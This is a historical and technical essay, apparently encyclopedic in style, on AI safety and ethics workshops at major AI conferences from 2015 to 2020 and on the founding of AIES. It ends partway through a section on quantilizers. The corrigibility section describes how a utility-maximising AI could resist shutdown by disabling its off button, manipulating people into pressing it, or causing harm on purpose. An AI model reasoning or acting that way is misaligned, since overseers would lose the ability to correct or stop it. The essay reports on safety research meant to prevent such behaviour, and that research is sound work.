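# AI safety workshops and symposia at the major AI and machine learning conferences, 2015–2020

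## What were these conferences, and what did a workshop at one of them mean?

Between 2015 and 2020, the main research conferences on artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning began to host meetings on the ethics and safety of AI systems. Most of these were workshops, which are sessions of half a day to two days that a few researchers run alongside a larger conference, with their own programme. Speakers discussed biased predictions, autonomous weapons and, at some workshops, machines that might one day become more capable than the people who built them. A common explanation for these meetings is the influence of popular books on the dangers of AI, above all *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Testing that explanation requires the dates of the meetings and some idea of how much a conference commits itself to when it hosts a workshop.

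### The four conferences

AAAI is the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society in the United States. IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, is older. It had met in odd-numbered years since 1969, according to *News and Events*, a listing by the Amsterdam logic institute ILLC, and it became annual after 2015. Both conferences cover all of AI, with machine learning as one branch alongside planning, search, logic, robotics and game theory. The 2015 IJCAI meeting in Buenos Aires had separate tracks for machine learning, knowledge representation (how to put facts and rules into a form a program can reason with) and computational sustainability, and its theme was AI and the arts (IJCAI, 2015).

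ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, and NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS until 2017), are narrower than IJCAI. They focus on programs that improve by finding patterns in data, whereas older programs followed rules that somebody wrote out. Most of the growth in these years was at machine learning conferences. AI Index (2018), a yearly statistical survey of the field, put attendance at NeurIPS at 4.8 times its 2012 level and at ICML at 6.8 times, while conferences on symbolic reasoning had grown little. A safety workshop at ICML therefore probably met among people who were building the systems it discussed, while a good part of the audience at IJCAI worked on something else.

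| Conference | Scope | Attendance, 2015 | Attendance, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | all of AI | no printed figure | 4,884 |
| IJCAI | all of AI | no printed figure | no meeting that year |
| ICML | machine learning | about 1,670 | 10,806 (online) |
| NIPS / NeurIPS | machine learning | 3,852 | 22,011 (online) |

The NeurIPS numbers come from the conference's own fact sheet, NeurIPS (2020), and the 2020 ICML figure comes from a similar sheet, ICML (2024). The AAAI numbers come from AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), which charts the 2015 attendance of AAAI and IJCAI without printing the figures. The chart labels IJCAI's attendance as 3,015, evidently the 2019 count, since IJCAI postponed its 2020 meeting to January 2021.

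The last column exaggerates the growth of the machine learning conferences, because the pandemic moved ICML and NeurIPS online in 2020, where nobody had to travel. AAAI had already met in person in New York that February. In 2019, the last year before the pandemic, NeurIPS drew 13,000 people and ICML 6,483, each between three and four times its 2015 attendance.

The number of papers also grew. *A Summary of the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Morris, Koenig and colleagues, 2015) reports 1,991 submissions and 539 acceptances at AAAI in January 2015. The 2020 conference reviewed 7,737 papers and accepted 1,591, according to Synced (2019). The workshop programmes grew more slowly. AAAI had 16 workshops in 2015 (Albrecht, Beck and colleagues, 2015, *Reports on the 2015 AAAI Workshop Series*) and 23 in 2020 (Bang, Barash and colleagues, 2020, *The Association for the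 Advancement of Artificial Intelligence 2020 Workshop Program*). At NeurIPS the number went from 38 to 60. The number of safety workshops might therefore have risen somewhat without anyone in the field changing their mind.

### How a workshop came about

Researchers propose a workshop by sending the conference's workshop chairs a topic and a plan for the day, and the chairs choose among the proposals. The entry for an optimisation workshop in the NIPS (2015) programme still opens "Dear NIPS Workshop Chairs", apparently because its organisers used their proposal as the description. Much of their case is that the workshop had run every year since 2008 to packed rooms, so they evidently thought the chairs would consider demand.

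In 2015, IJCAI warned people proposing workshops that it might ask them to merge those on similar subjects. It offered a meeting place, general publicity and electronic distribution of the papers. The workshop organisers had to build the website, advertise for contributions and deliver the finished notes by mid-June.

Once the chairs had accepted a workshop, they mostly left it to its organisers. ICML (2015) described the format, style and content of accepted workshops as "under the control of the workshop organizers and largely autonomous". Organisers also chose the papers, with little time to read them closely. ICML suggested that workshops take submissions until 1 May and answer authors by 10 May. NIPS (2015) set final deadlines of 10 October for submissions and 24 October for decisions, so organisers who took submissions until the last day had two weeks to review them. A workshop could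 also skip review entirely and consist only of people its organisers had invited, since NIPS (2012) had told organisers that a call for contributions "is not required".

The main track, the conference's own fully reviewed papers, was much larger than a workshop. According to the IEEE Signal Processing Society, 1,524 reviewers wrote 10,625 reviews of 1,838 papers for NIPS in 2015, nearly six per paper. The conference accepted 403 of the papers, about 22 per cent.

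Workshop papers were published in different ways. AAAI (2015) issued collections of that year's workshop papers under its own name, including one titled *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*. By 2020, papers from AAAI's workshop on AI safety appeared in CEUR Workshop Proceedings, a series separate from the AAAI Press volumes for the main conference (listed in the bibliography researchr under *aaai 2020*). The commercial publisher Springer published revised versions of selected papers from a 2015 ICML workshop on medical imaging (researchr, *icml 2015*). A citation to a paper "at AAAI" or "at ICML" therefore may not show how the paper was published, and readers may need to check the volume it appeared in.

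In 2015 NIPS introduced symposia, longer sessions held in parallel on the Thursday between the main conference and the workshops. NIPS (2015) described their goal as presenting "topical material on a single broad theme" to the main conference audience. In its call for workshops, by contrast, NIPS (2015) asked for a more precise research topic and a medium-sized audience. There were only three symposia that year, compared with 38 workshops, so the choice of social impact of machine learning as the topic of one symposium is stronger evidence of what the conference's leaders thought their members should hear than the choice of a workshop topic would be. NIPS (2017) said it was especially keen to have symposia on the broader impact of the field.

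A co-located conference is even more independent. The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which first met in February 2018, has its own reviewers and proceedings but shares AAAI's dates and city. AAAI's published 2020 schedule lists it on the opening Friday next to the tutorials and workshops, so a visitor could easily have mistaken it for one of them.

An accepted workshop shows little about the opinion of a field. The chairs judged that a topic deserved a day's discussion, but most of the conference could still have thought it misguided. NIPS told organisers in its 2015 call that workshops should encourage "the discussion of controversial issues". The organisers, who had proposed the topic because they cared about it, then picked the papers. NIPS paid no travel costs for workshop speakers but noted that some workshops had found external funds to bring them in. Chairs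 with limited rooms did have to prefer some proposals over others, and a workshop that came back year after year had presumably found an audience. This is evidence that people were interested in the topic, but not that they agreed about it. Even a main-track acceptance shows only that reviewers found one paper sound and new enough.

### Ethics, safety and value alignment

The events went by several overlapping names. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), a paper that grew out of a conference on the future of AI in early 2015, is a useful guide to them. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that later sponsored several of the workshops.

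Their paper puts law and ethics under one heading, which covers questions such as who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, or how the car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, is a typical paper with this label. It considers two ways of giving a machine moral judgement: extending game theory to cover moral reasons, and training a program on people's verdicts about particular cases.

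Under a separate heading, robustness, the paper places four technical problems. Verification asks whether a system meets its formal specification, and validity whether meeting that specification gives the behaviour people want. Security means keeping attackers from manipulating the system, and control means keeping the ability to correct it once it is running. The difference between verification and validity is worth spelling out, since "value alignment" grows out of it. A proof about a system has the form

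*if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ.*

A system can still do harm even if such a proof is correct. The assumption φ may be false in the real world, as when a car meets weather its designers never considered, or the requirement ψ may be wrong. Russell and his co-authors give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible, and which can also empty its container. It will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. No further proof can catch this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

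Safety, as the workshops used the word, covers both failures. Its best-known statement from these years, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, discusses accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because that gets the job done faster. Value alignment is the narrower problem of making a system pursue what people actually want when their statement of it is faulty. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, for example, a robot starts out not knowing its objective and has to work it out from what a person does.

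Each of these problems has a near-term form, which concerns systems that existed at the time, and a long-term form, which concerns far more capable ones. Russell and his co-authors compare work on the long-term form to insurance. They argue that a modest outlay makes sense even if the chance of such systems arriving is not high, just as homeowners insure their houses without expecting a fire. The analogy supports a modest outlay if the chance is not negligible and early research would still be useful later, though a sceptic could deny either condition.

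The workshops' names were a poor guide to their content. At AAAI's ethics workshop in January 2015, for example, researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit concerned with long-term safety, presented a paper on building machines that let their operators switch them off.

### Before 2015

AAAI had considered long-term risk once before, in 2008, when its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a panel of leading researchers with Bart Selman of Cornell as co-chair. One subgroup took up popular fears about losing control of AI, another shorter-term problems such as privacy and criminal misuse, and a third ethics and law. After months of email and telephone calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, the site of the 1975 meeting on the hazards of genetic engineering. The interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term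 AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), records "overall skepticism" about large-scale loss of control and about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. One subgroup proposed outreach to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. But the panel also wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave, a request much like the one in the 2015 paper. Members presented the findings in an hour-long session at IJCAI that July, according to the conference programme (IJCAI, 2009).

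Some panellists thought that outsiders' sense of urgency came partly from Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* and a film then in preparation. Selman, one well-placed participant, recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as alarmist. Five years later, by Selman's account, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work.

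A separate line of work began in December 2014, when Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised a workshop at NIPS on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, which moved to ICML the next summer. It dealt with discrimination by systems already in use, for instance in lending or hiring, and did not grow out of worries about superintelligence. Those worries had also reached the conferences by July 2015, when the IJCAI welcome message said that excitement about AI had been "tempered by concern from well-known scientists".

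### The books

Five popular books of the period argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, or explain the research of people who think so. The dates are for first publication.

| Date | Book | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2014 (Oxford University Press; September in the US) | Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | A machine much more intelligent than people could escape their control for good, so they need a method of control before they build one. |
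| 29 August 2017 (Knopf) | Max Tegmark, *Life 3.0* | Very different futures with superhuman AI are possible, and people should decide now which they want. |
| 8 October 2019 (Viking) | Stuart Russell, *Human Compatible* | Machines should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. |
| 5 March 2020 (Bloomsbury; later that month in the US) | Toby Ord, *The Precipice* | Of the threats to humanity's survival over the next century, AI that does not share human values is the largest. |
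| 6 October 2020 (Norton) | Brian Christian, *The Alignment Problem* | Bias in today's systems and the control of future ones are parts of one problem, which researchers have begun to work on. |

Only Bostrom's had been published when AAAI's ethics workshop met in January 2015, so the other four could only have affected later events.

People who organised or spoke at the events also wrote books. Roman Yampolskiy's *Artificial Superintelligence* (CRC Press, June 2015) treats the control of superintelligent machines as a problem of engineering and computer security. Murray Shanahan, one of the organisers of the NIPS symposium, surveyed the possible routes to human-level AI and their consequences in *The Technological Singularity* (MIT Press, August 2015). Toby Walsh published *It's Alive!*, a general account of AI's past and prospects, in 2017 and *2062* in 2018. The second title is the year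 by which experts in Walsh's survey expected machines to match people. Walsh doubts that a runaway intelligence explosion is likely and worries more about weapons and jobs, so neither book belongs with the five in the table.

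## How did a one-day ethics workshop at AAAI become a separate conference?

AAAI hosted a one-day workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas, on 25 January 2015. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, edited its papers. AAAI hosted further workshops in 2016 and 2017, and in 2018 it launched a full conference on the same subjects with another scientific society. Papers about controlling very capable machines appeared every year alongside work on jobs, weapons and robots' moral choices, but they were less prominent at the conference than at the workshops.

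### Austin, 2015

The computer science bibliography dblp lists 14 papers from the first workshop (*AAAI Workshop*, 2015). Judging by their titles, six are about machine ethics, which means trying to make a machine's decisions morally acceptable. Five, including MIRI's paper on off switches and one by Max Tegmark, are about systems much more capable than those of the time. The other three include one by Emanuelle Burton, Judy Goldsmith and Nicholas Mattei on teaching AI ethics through science fiction, and one by Miles Brundage on the future of work.

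One of the speakers described the day in the University of Liverpool's *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics* (2015), a blog post whose title called the workshop a conference three years before the separate conference began. Nearly all the talks on moral dilemmas used the same example, in which a train will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The researchers wanted to know what changes when a computer is involved. For example, if a computer advises the person who controls the switch, may it lie and say that the second track is empty, or tell the person that diverting the train would make them a hero?

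Other speakers presented designs. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson asked how serious a missed dose of medicine must be before a machine that helps patients at home should report it. They proposed comparing the machine's decisions with those of a board of ethicists, and using the ethicists' explanations to correct it. The Liverpool group worked on a robot, originally Alan Winfield's, that can choose to bump into a person to stop them falling into a hole. A filter discards every option in which the robot keeps out of the way, because the person would then fall in. The group used model checking, an automatic search through the states a program can reach, to prove that the filter ranked options as its programmer intended. This is verification in the sense used by Russell and his co-authors, so it doesn't show whether the programmer's priorities were good.

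People in the audience doubted that a separate ethical filter would work in more complicated situations. Many preferred a utility function, which gives each option a single score that combines moral and practical considerations, so that the machine always chooses the option with the highest score. But a machine that learns this way might start avoiding situations in which its human trainer would make it choose a lower-scoring option. MIRI's paper dealt with that problem, so people worried about superintelligence and people working on household robots had something to discuss.

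The main conference covered related subjects. Morris and colleagues mention invited talks on the future of AI and on what people will do if machines can do almost any work, a tutorial on technological unemployment, and a debate on autonomous weapons. These are better evidence of what AAAI's leaders thought important than the workshop is, because they were part of the conference's own programme.

The debate set Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, against Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch, with the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich as moderator. In *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Goose called for a treaty against weapons that choose and attack targets without further human decision. Some of his objections would apply however good the technology became: many people think it wrong for a machine to decide who dies, and it could be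 hard to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful killing. His other objections depend on what robots can do. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians outweighs the military gain, and Goose doubted that a robot could make that judgement.

That August, Georgia Tech's *Ron Arkin Discusses Why a Ban on Warfighting Robots is Premature* (2015) presented the opposing case. Arkin wanted research to continue because robots might cause fewer civilian casualties than human soldiers, though he did not oppose a ban in principle. Goose admitted that nobody could prove robots would never be good enough, but replied that nobody could prove they would be, and put the burden of proof on whoever wants the weapon. Goose also cited the 1995 ban on blinding lasers to show that governments can prohibit a weapon in advance. This doesn't fully answer Arkin, since a ban would lead to more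 deaths if the robots turned out to be more careful than soldiers.

Goose asked AAAI to issue a statement against such weapons, saying it would be "extremely influential". In July 2015, at IJCAI in Buenos Aires, Walsh and Stuart Russell announced an open letter on the subject. More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed it, including 14 current and past presidents of the field's organisations, according to *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015).

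### Phoenix, 2016

The second workshop, retitled AI, Ethics, and Society, met in Phoenix, Arizona, on 13 February 2016. Its seven editors, listed in dblp's *AAAI Workshop* (2016), included Walsh, Russell, Sven Koenig and Blai Bonet. Koenig and Bonet had chaired the programme of the whole AAAI conference the year before, so people near the centre of AAAI had evidently taken an interest.

The morning was for submitted papers. A provisional schedule, the Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016), lists seven talks and six posters, and about half the titles are about machines far more advanced than those of the time. Jessica Taylor presented quantilizers, a way of limiting how hard a machine pursues its goal. Roman Yampolskiy classified the ways in which an AI system might become dangerous. Among the rest, Benjamin Kuipers spoke on giving robots a human-like morality, and Mark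 Riedl and Brent Harrison had a poster on teaching machines human values through stories.

In the afternoon, researchers with FLI grants presented their work in sessions listed on the schedule as "AI & Safety". Conn (2016) names 11 of them in *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights*, an account for FLI's website, including Vincent Conitzer, Francesca Rossi, Manuela Veloso, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares. Some of this research applied to existing systems. Fuxin Li explained how changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a program misidentify it. Benjamin Rubinstein showed how small changes to a picture of one face could make a program mistake it for someone else's.

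FLI had chosen these projects for funding, so the afternoon is weaker evidence than the morning of what AAAI's members wanted to hear. Conn even calls the event the "AI, Ethics, and Safety Workshop", though the proceedings use a different title.

The provisional schedule is also unreliable about who took part. It lists Russell on the closing panel, for instance, but Conn does not mention him as a speaker or panellist. The actual panellists were Rossi, Soares, Dietterich (by then AAAI's president), Yampolskiy, Stefano Ermon, Conitzer and Rubinstein. They spent an hour discussing what safety researchers should do next. Much of the discussion was about misuse. An AI system might help voters find the candidate who suits them best, for example, but its designers could secretly build it to favour one. Judy Goldsmith asked from the audience whether an AI should be able to feel pain, and the panel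 argued over whether anyone could, or should, create a machine that suffers.

### Walsh's case against the singularity

Walsh's talk was the most disputed of the day. The paper behind it, *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016), describes the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence begins to grow exponentially, soon far exceeding human intelligence. It cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as one of the works that predict this and treat it as a threat to humanity.

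The prediction rests on an assumption about successive machines. Suppose each one is more intelligent than the last by the same fraction *r*. A machine that starts with intelligence *I₀* will then, after *n* generations, have reached

*Iₙ = I₀(1 + r)ⁿ*

and this is exponential growth. The philosopher David Chalmers had defended a version of the argument, on the premise that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next machine. Several of Walsh's six objections are reasons to doubt that premise.

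One is that the gains may shrink. AI researchers often make quick progress on a problem and then get stuck. If each improvement is only half the size of the one before, the total is

*I₀(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2I₀*

so the machine could go on improving itself forever without ever becoming more than twice as intelligent as it was at the start.

Another objection, which Walsh considers among the strongest, is that being good at a task differs from being able to get better at learning. Neural networks had recently become much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved the learning algorithms, which people still had to improve by hand. People also find it much easier to get better at a particular skill than at learning in general. Conn reports that in the talk Walsh gave the example of languages, which are as hard to learn as ever.

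The remaining four objections are shorter:

- Speed is not intelligence. A dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.
- Human intelligence is one point on a long scale, and there is no particular reason why runaway growth should begin there. Walsh allows that it might begin at some other point.
- Physical laws limit any machine, and intelligence may have further limits of its own.
- Some problems are too hard for any computer of the usual kind, however fast, and some have no general method of solution at all.

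Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied to all six, and thanked Walsh for encouraging the reply. Yampolskiy had made nearly the same objections in a 2015 paper but thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not. To the point about shrinking gains, Yampolskiy answers that a sum can grow without limit even when its terms keep getting smaller, as in

*1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … = ∞*

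This is correct, and it shows that diminishing returns need not limit total growth, but it's a poor model of an explosion. The first thousand terms add up to about 7.5 and the first million to about 14.4, so such growth would be extremely slow unless each generation also arrived much sooner than the last. Walsh had denied that growth would be exponential, and the example gives no reason to think it would be. Yampolskiy's other suggestion, that an improving machine may also find more valuable improvements, supports his case better because the gains might then not shrink.

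On learning to learn, Yampolskiy points out that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. That seems right, but the research might still become harder faster than the machine became better at it. Yampolskiy concedes that this is probably Walsh's strongest objection. The objections from physical limits and computational difficulty are weaker, because a machine could be subject to both and still be far more intelligent than any person. Walsh admits that human intelligence may be nowhere near the limit. As for the dog, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey of research on machines with general intelligence, cites the argument that an AI system might also have better mental representations than people, which would make its thinking better as well as faster.

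Walsh's scepticism was narrower than the paper's title suggests. The paper predicts machines of superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years, and denies only that a runaway process would produce them. Walsh thought people might have to program much of that intelligence themselves, "painfully", and ended the talk with worries about weapons and unemployment.

Members of the audience objected during and after the talk. Tegmark got a laugh by observing that Walsh was saying a singularity might not happen, the audience was saying it might, and both could be right. He added that research and planning were sensible as long as nobody was sure. This is much the same as the insurance argument in the paper Tegmark had written with Russell, and Walsh could have accepted it. Walsh was the workshop's most prominent sceptic and also one of its editors, so its organisers can't all have been persuaded by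 Bostrom's book.

### San Francisco, 2017

Walsh chaired the third workshop, on 4 February 2017, with a committee of Paula Boddington and Miles Brundage of Oxford, Joanna Bryson of Bath, Goldsmith of Kentucky and Kuipers of Michigan. The full programme, given in AAAI's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* (2017), had ten contributed talks and no separate sessions for FLI's grant holders. Milind Tambe gave the invited talk, on using AI for social good.

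Two or three of the ten contributed talks were about the dangers of advanced AI. Russell and his Berkeley colleagues Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel contributed one on whether a machine would let people switch it off, and Shabnam Ozlati and Yampolskiy contributed one on safety standards. Machine ethics took up more of the day. The Andersons returned with their case-based method, and Conitzer and colleagues presented their paper on moral decision making.

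The list of suggested topics had changed too. In 2017, "value alignment in autonomous systems" replaced the previous year's "AI as a threat to or saviour for humanity". The new phrase suited people with quite different interests, as the closing panel, "Value Alignment: what and how?", illustrates. Walsh chaired it, and the panellists were Conitzer; Russell, who wanted machines to be uncertain about their objectives; and Matthias Scheutz, who had just presented a paper with two colleagues on whether value alignment would be enough to keep systems accountable.

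### New Orleans, 2018

AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a much larger society covering all of computing, backed the new conference, AIES. ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI) explained the reasons in *New Conference*, an announcement with a call for papers. AI was spreading through everyday life and raising concerns about value alignment, biased data, regulation and lost jobs. ACM and AAAI believed that only several disciplines working together could address these concerns, and they wanted a scientific setting for that work.

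A workshop was badly suited to that purpose. Lawyers and economists generally want to publish in journals, and some journals refuse work that has already appeared in conference proceedings. AIES therefore let authors publish only a one-page abstract and keep the full paper for a journal. The organisers promised peer review by a committee with members from all the relevant fields, and allowed over six weeks between the paper deadline and decisions, much longer than workshop organisers at the machine learning conferences had. The proceedings would appear in ACM's digital library.

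AIES was clearly the successor to the three workshops, although the announcement doesn't mention them. It kept the title AI, Ethics, and Society. Four of the six organisers of the 2017 workshop (Boddington, Goldsmith, Kuipers and Walsh) joined its programme committee. Conitzer, Rossi and Koenig, who had all spoken at the workshops or edited their papers, sat on its steering committee. The societies were now more committed. AAAI had only hosted the workshops, but it organised AIES jointly with ACM.

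AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) gives the dates as 1–3 February, so a date of "February 13" is probably a misprint. The programme had four areas, each with its own chair: Rossi, of IBM and the University of Padova, for AI; the legal scholar Gary Marchant for law; the philosopher Huw Price for philosophy; and Jason Furman, who had been President Obama's chief economist, for jobs. The sponsors were FLI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, both concerned with threats to humanity's survival, along with DeepMind's ethics group, IBM, the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and Tulane University.

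Tulane held the opening event, a public panel on "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence". The organisers' description mostly covers present-day issues, and lists value alignment alongside data handling, bias, regulation and jobs. They also promised "best selling authors", but none of the five people who wrote the risk books was on the panel. The panellists were Boddington, Furman, the technology ethicist Wendell Wallach and Peter Stone, a robotics and machine learning researcher.

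Over the next two days the conference had eight sessions of four papers each. Only one session was labeled value alignment, and its papers had little in common. Ryan Carey examined how a machine that learns its objective from people might still resist correction. In the same session, Collin Johnson and Kuipers described a robot that learns social norms for moving around among people. Four papers were about bias and fairness, a subject that had not appeared in the title of any submitted paper at the three workshops. Law had eight papers, and ethics and policy had four. Fairness, law and policy made up half of the 32 talks, and value alignment an eighth. Jobs had no paper session, only an invited talk by the Harvard economist Richard Freeman, with Furman as the discussant.

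The invited talks were also practical. Iyad Rahwan and Edmond Awad of MIT presented the Moral Machine, an online game that had collected 40 million decisions from three million people about what a self-driving car should do in an emergency. They found large differences between groups of countries. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, argued that good values would not be enough for such a car, because two good values can conflict and leave no right answer. He thought this would happen in crashes and also in ordinary driving, for instance when choosing where to place the car in its lane.

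*AAAI 2018 Notes* (Abel, 2018) describes the session on governance. Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed an informal international organisation to coordinate national policies on AI. Marchant and Wallach thought legislation would be too slow and preferred "soft law", meaning standards and guidelines without legal force. They proposed a committee to coordinate the many bodies already writing them. Someone in the audience asked how companies could be made to follow unenforceable rules. Marchant agreed that this was a major weakness, and said liability insurance was one source of growing pressure on companies.

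In the same session, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race between nations was itself dangerous because it could start a real race, in which competitors might neglect safety to win. Their paper shared the conference's best paper prize with one by Rahul Iyer and colleagues on a way to show users what happens inside a learning system so that they can understand its decisions.

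AIES met alongside AAAI again in Honolulu in January 2019 and in New York in February 2020.

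## What technical ideas did the value alignment papers put forward?

Most of the value alignment papers at these meetings start from a machine that has a utility function and chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. The people who write the function may get it wrong, as with the robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt so that it can clean it up again. To limit the damage, researchers proposed designing a machine to accept shutdown, pursue its goal less intensely, remain unsure what the goal is, or work without a single utility function.

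### Corrigibility

The paper on off switches at AAAI's 2015 workshop was *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), written by three MIRI researchers and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It calls a system corrigible if the system cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. The software of the time could not resist correction, but a machine able to make its own plans would normally have a reason to. If it maximises a utility function *U*, it will usually achieve less of *U* if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to resist even without a survival instinct. It would resist even if it knew that its programmers had meant to give it the other goal, because it would judge the change by *U*.

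MIRI announced the paper in October 2014 (*New paper*, 2014), three and a half months after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. Soares and colleagues borrow terms from the book, such as "perverse instantiation" for a solution that fits the wording of a goal but not its intention. But the central problem didn't come from the book. They cite earlier versions of the argument about resistance, including two from 2008, by Stephen Omohundro and by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also co-wrote the paper.

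Soares and colleagues reject the idea of penalising behaviour such as deception or tampering with the shutdown switch, because the machine would still have a reason to look for forms of deception that the programmers' definition had missed. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. They want a machine that has no reason to deceive anyone.

To make the problem precise, they reduce it to three steps. The machine acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the machine acts again. The programmers have written a utility function *N*, their first attempt at saying what they want, and another, *S*, which rewards shutting down. They need to combine the two into a single function that meets five conditions:

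1. The machine shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to stop anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It builds other machines, or new versions of itself, only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues *N*.

The simplest way to combine the two utility functions is to use *N* if nobody presses the shutdown button and *S* if somebody does. Suppose that carrying on is worth 10, shutting down is worth 1, and there is an even chance that someone will press the button. The expected value is then 5.5. Disabling the button at a loss of 1 would raise it to 9, so the machine will do that if it can. Raising the value of shutdown to 100 creates the opposite problem, because the machine then does best by getting someone to press the button. It might even do harm on purpose to alarm people into pressing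 it.

The programmers could try to set the two values equal, but they wouldn't stay equal. A machine that won a lottery, for example, would suddenly have more to lose from shutdown. Armstrong had proposed a technique called utility indifference, which adjusts the balance for every action the machine might take. In the paper's version, if the machine's first action is *a*, its utility is

*N, if nobody presses the button*

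*S + f(a), if somebody does*

where the adjustment is

*f(a) = E[N | no press; a] − E[S | press; a]*

*E* is the expected value given the condition after the bar. In the example with values of 10 and 1, *f* is 9, so shutdown is worth 1 + 9 = 10, the same as carrying on. The machine will therefore not give up anything to change the chance that someone presses the button. Once someone has pressed it, nothing the machine does can alter *f*, so it does what *S* rewards and shuts down.

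Soares and colleagues then show that the formula goes wrong. Suppose the machine is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machinery stop when someone presses the button, but this takes a little longer and lowers *N* from 10 to 9.99. If it leaves this out, *N* stays at 10, but *S* falls to −1,000 because the machinery would keep running after a shutdown. The formula then sets *f* at 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, which cancels the penalty exactly. The unsafe software scores 10 and the safe software 9.99, so the machine writes the unsafe software, however large the penalty in *S*.

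The other example is about luck. Suppose *N* is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. A machine that only watches the coin expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then go unpressed only when the coin landed heads, so the expected value of *N* given no press would be 10. The formula would also give the machine 10 when the button was pressed, so the machine builds the arm. With a lottery instead of a coin, it would gamble wildly and arrange its own shutdown unless it won. A machine that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press the button.

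Soares and colleagues thought that calculating the expected values differently might fix the problem with the coin. They were less hopeful about the building site because conditions 4 and 5 are in tension. A machine that does exactly what *N* recommends until someone presses the button won't use any resources to keep the button working. Shutting down is also hard to define. If the machine immediately stopped controlling its cranes, it could endanger anyone near them.

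Researchers still use the five conditions. In January 2026, Nayebi restated them as the definition of corrigibility at an AAAI workshop on machine ethics. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no machine maximising a single stream of rewards can meet all five across a broad class of situations. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem.

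### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's talk at the 2016 workshop was about limiting how hard a machine optimises. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives Taylor's example of a machine told to make money on the stock market, which might cause a crash because its utility function doesn't penalise one. A maximiser looks for the most profitable strategies, and these may be strange ones that no human trader would try.

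A quantilizer starts from a set of possible actions and a probability distribution *D* over them, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to a fraction *q*, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to *D*. If *D* describes human behaviour, the quantilizer imitates people when *q* is 1. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions a person might take.

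How much harm could this do? Dropping the other actions makes the remaining ones more likely, but only by a factor of 1/*q*. If *Q(a)* is the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a*, then

*Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q*

Let *c(a)* be the harm that the action does and the utility function ignores, and suppose that it's never negative. To find the expected harm, multiply each action's harm by its probability and add up the results:

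*Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q = (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)*

The last sum is the expected harm from a person acting as usual, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that, even if nobody knows in advance what the harm might be.

Suppose a human trader has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a trade that does $1 million of damage, and no other trade does damage. The expected damage is $100 per trade. In the worst case, the damaging trades are also the most profitable, so the quantilizer keeps all of them.

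| Method | Highest chance of a damaging trade | Highest expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation (*q* = 1) | 1 in 10,000 | $100 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 |
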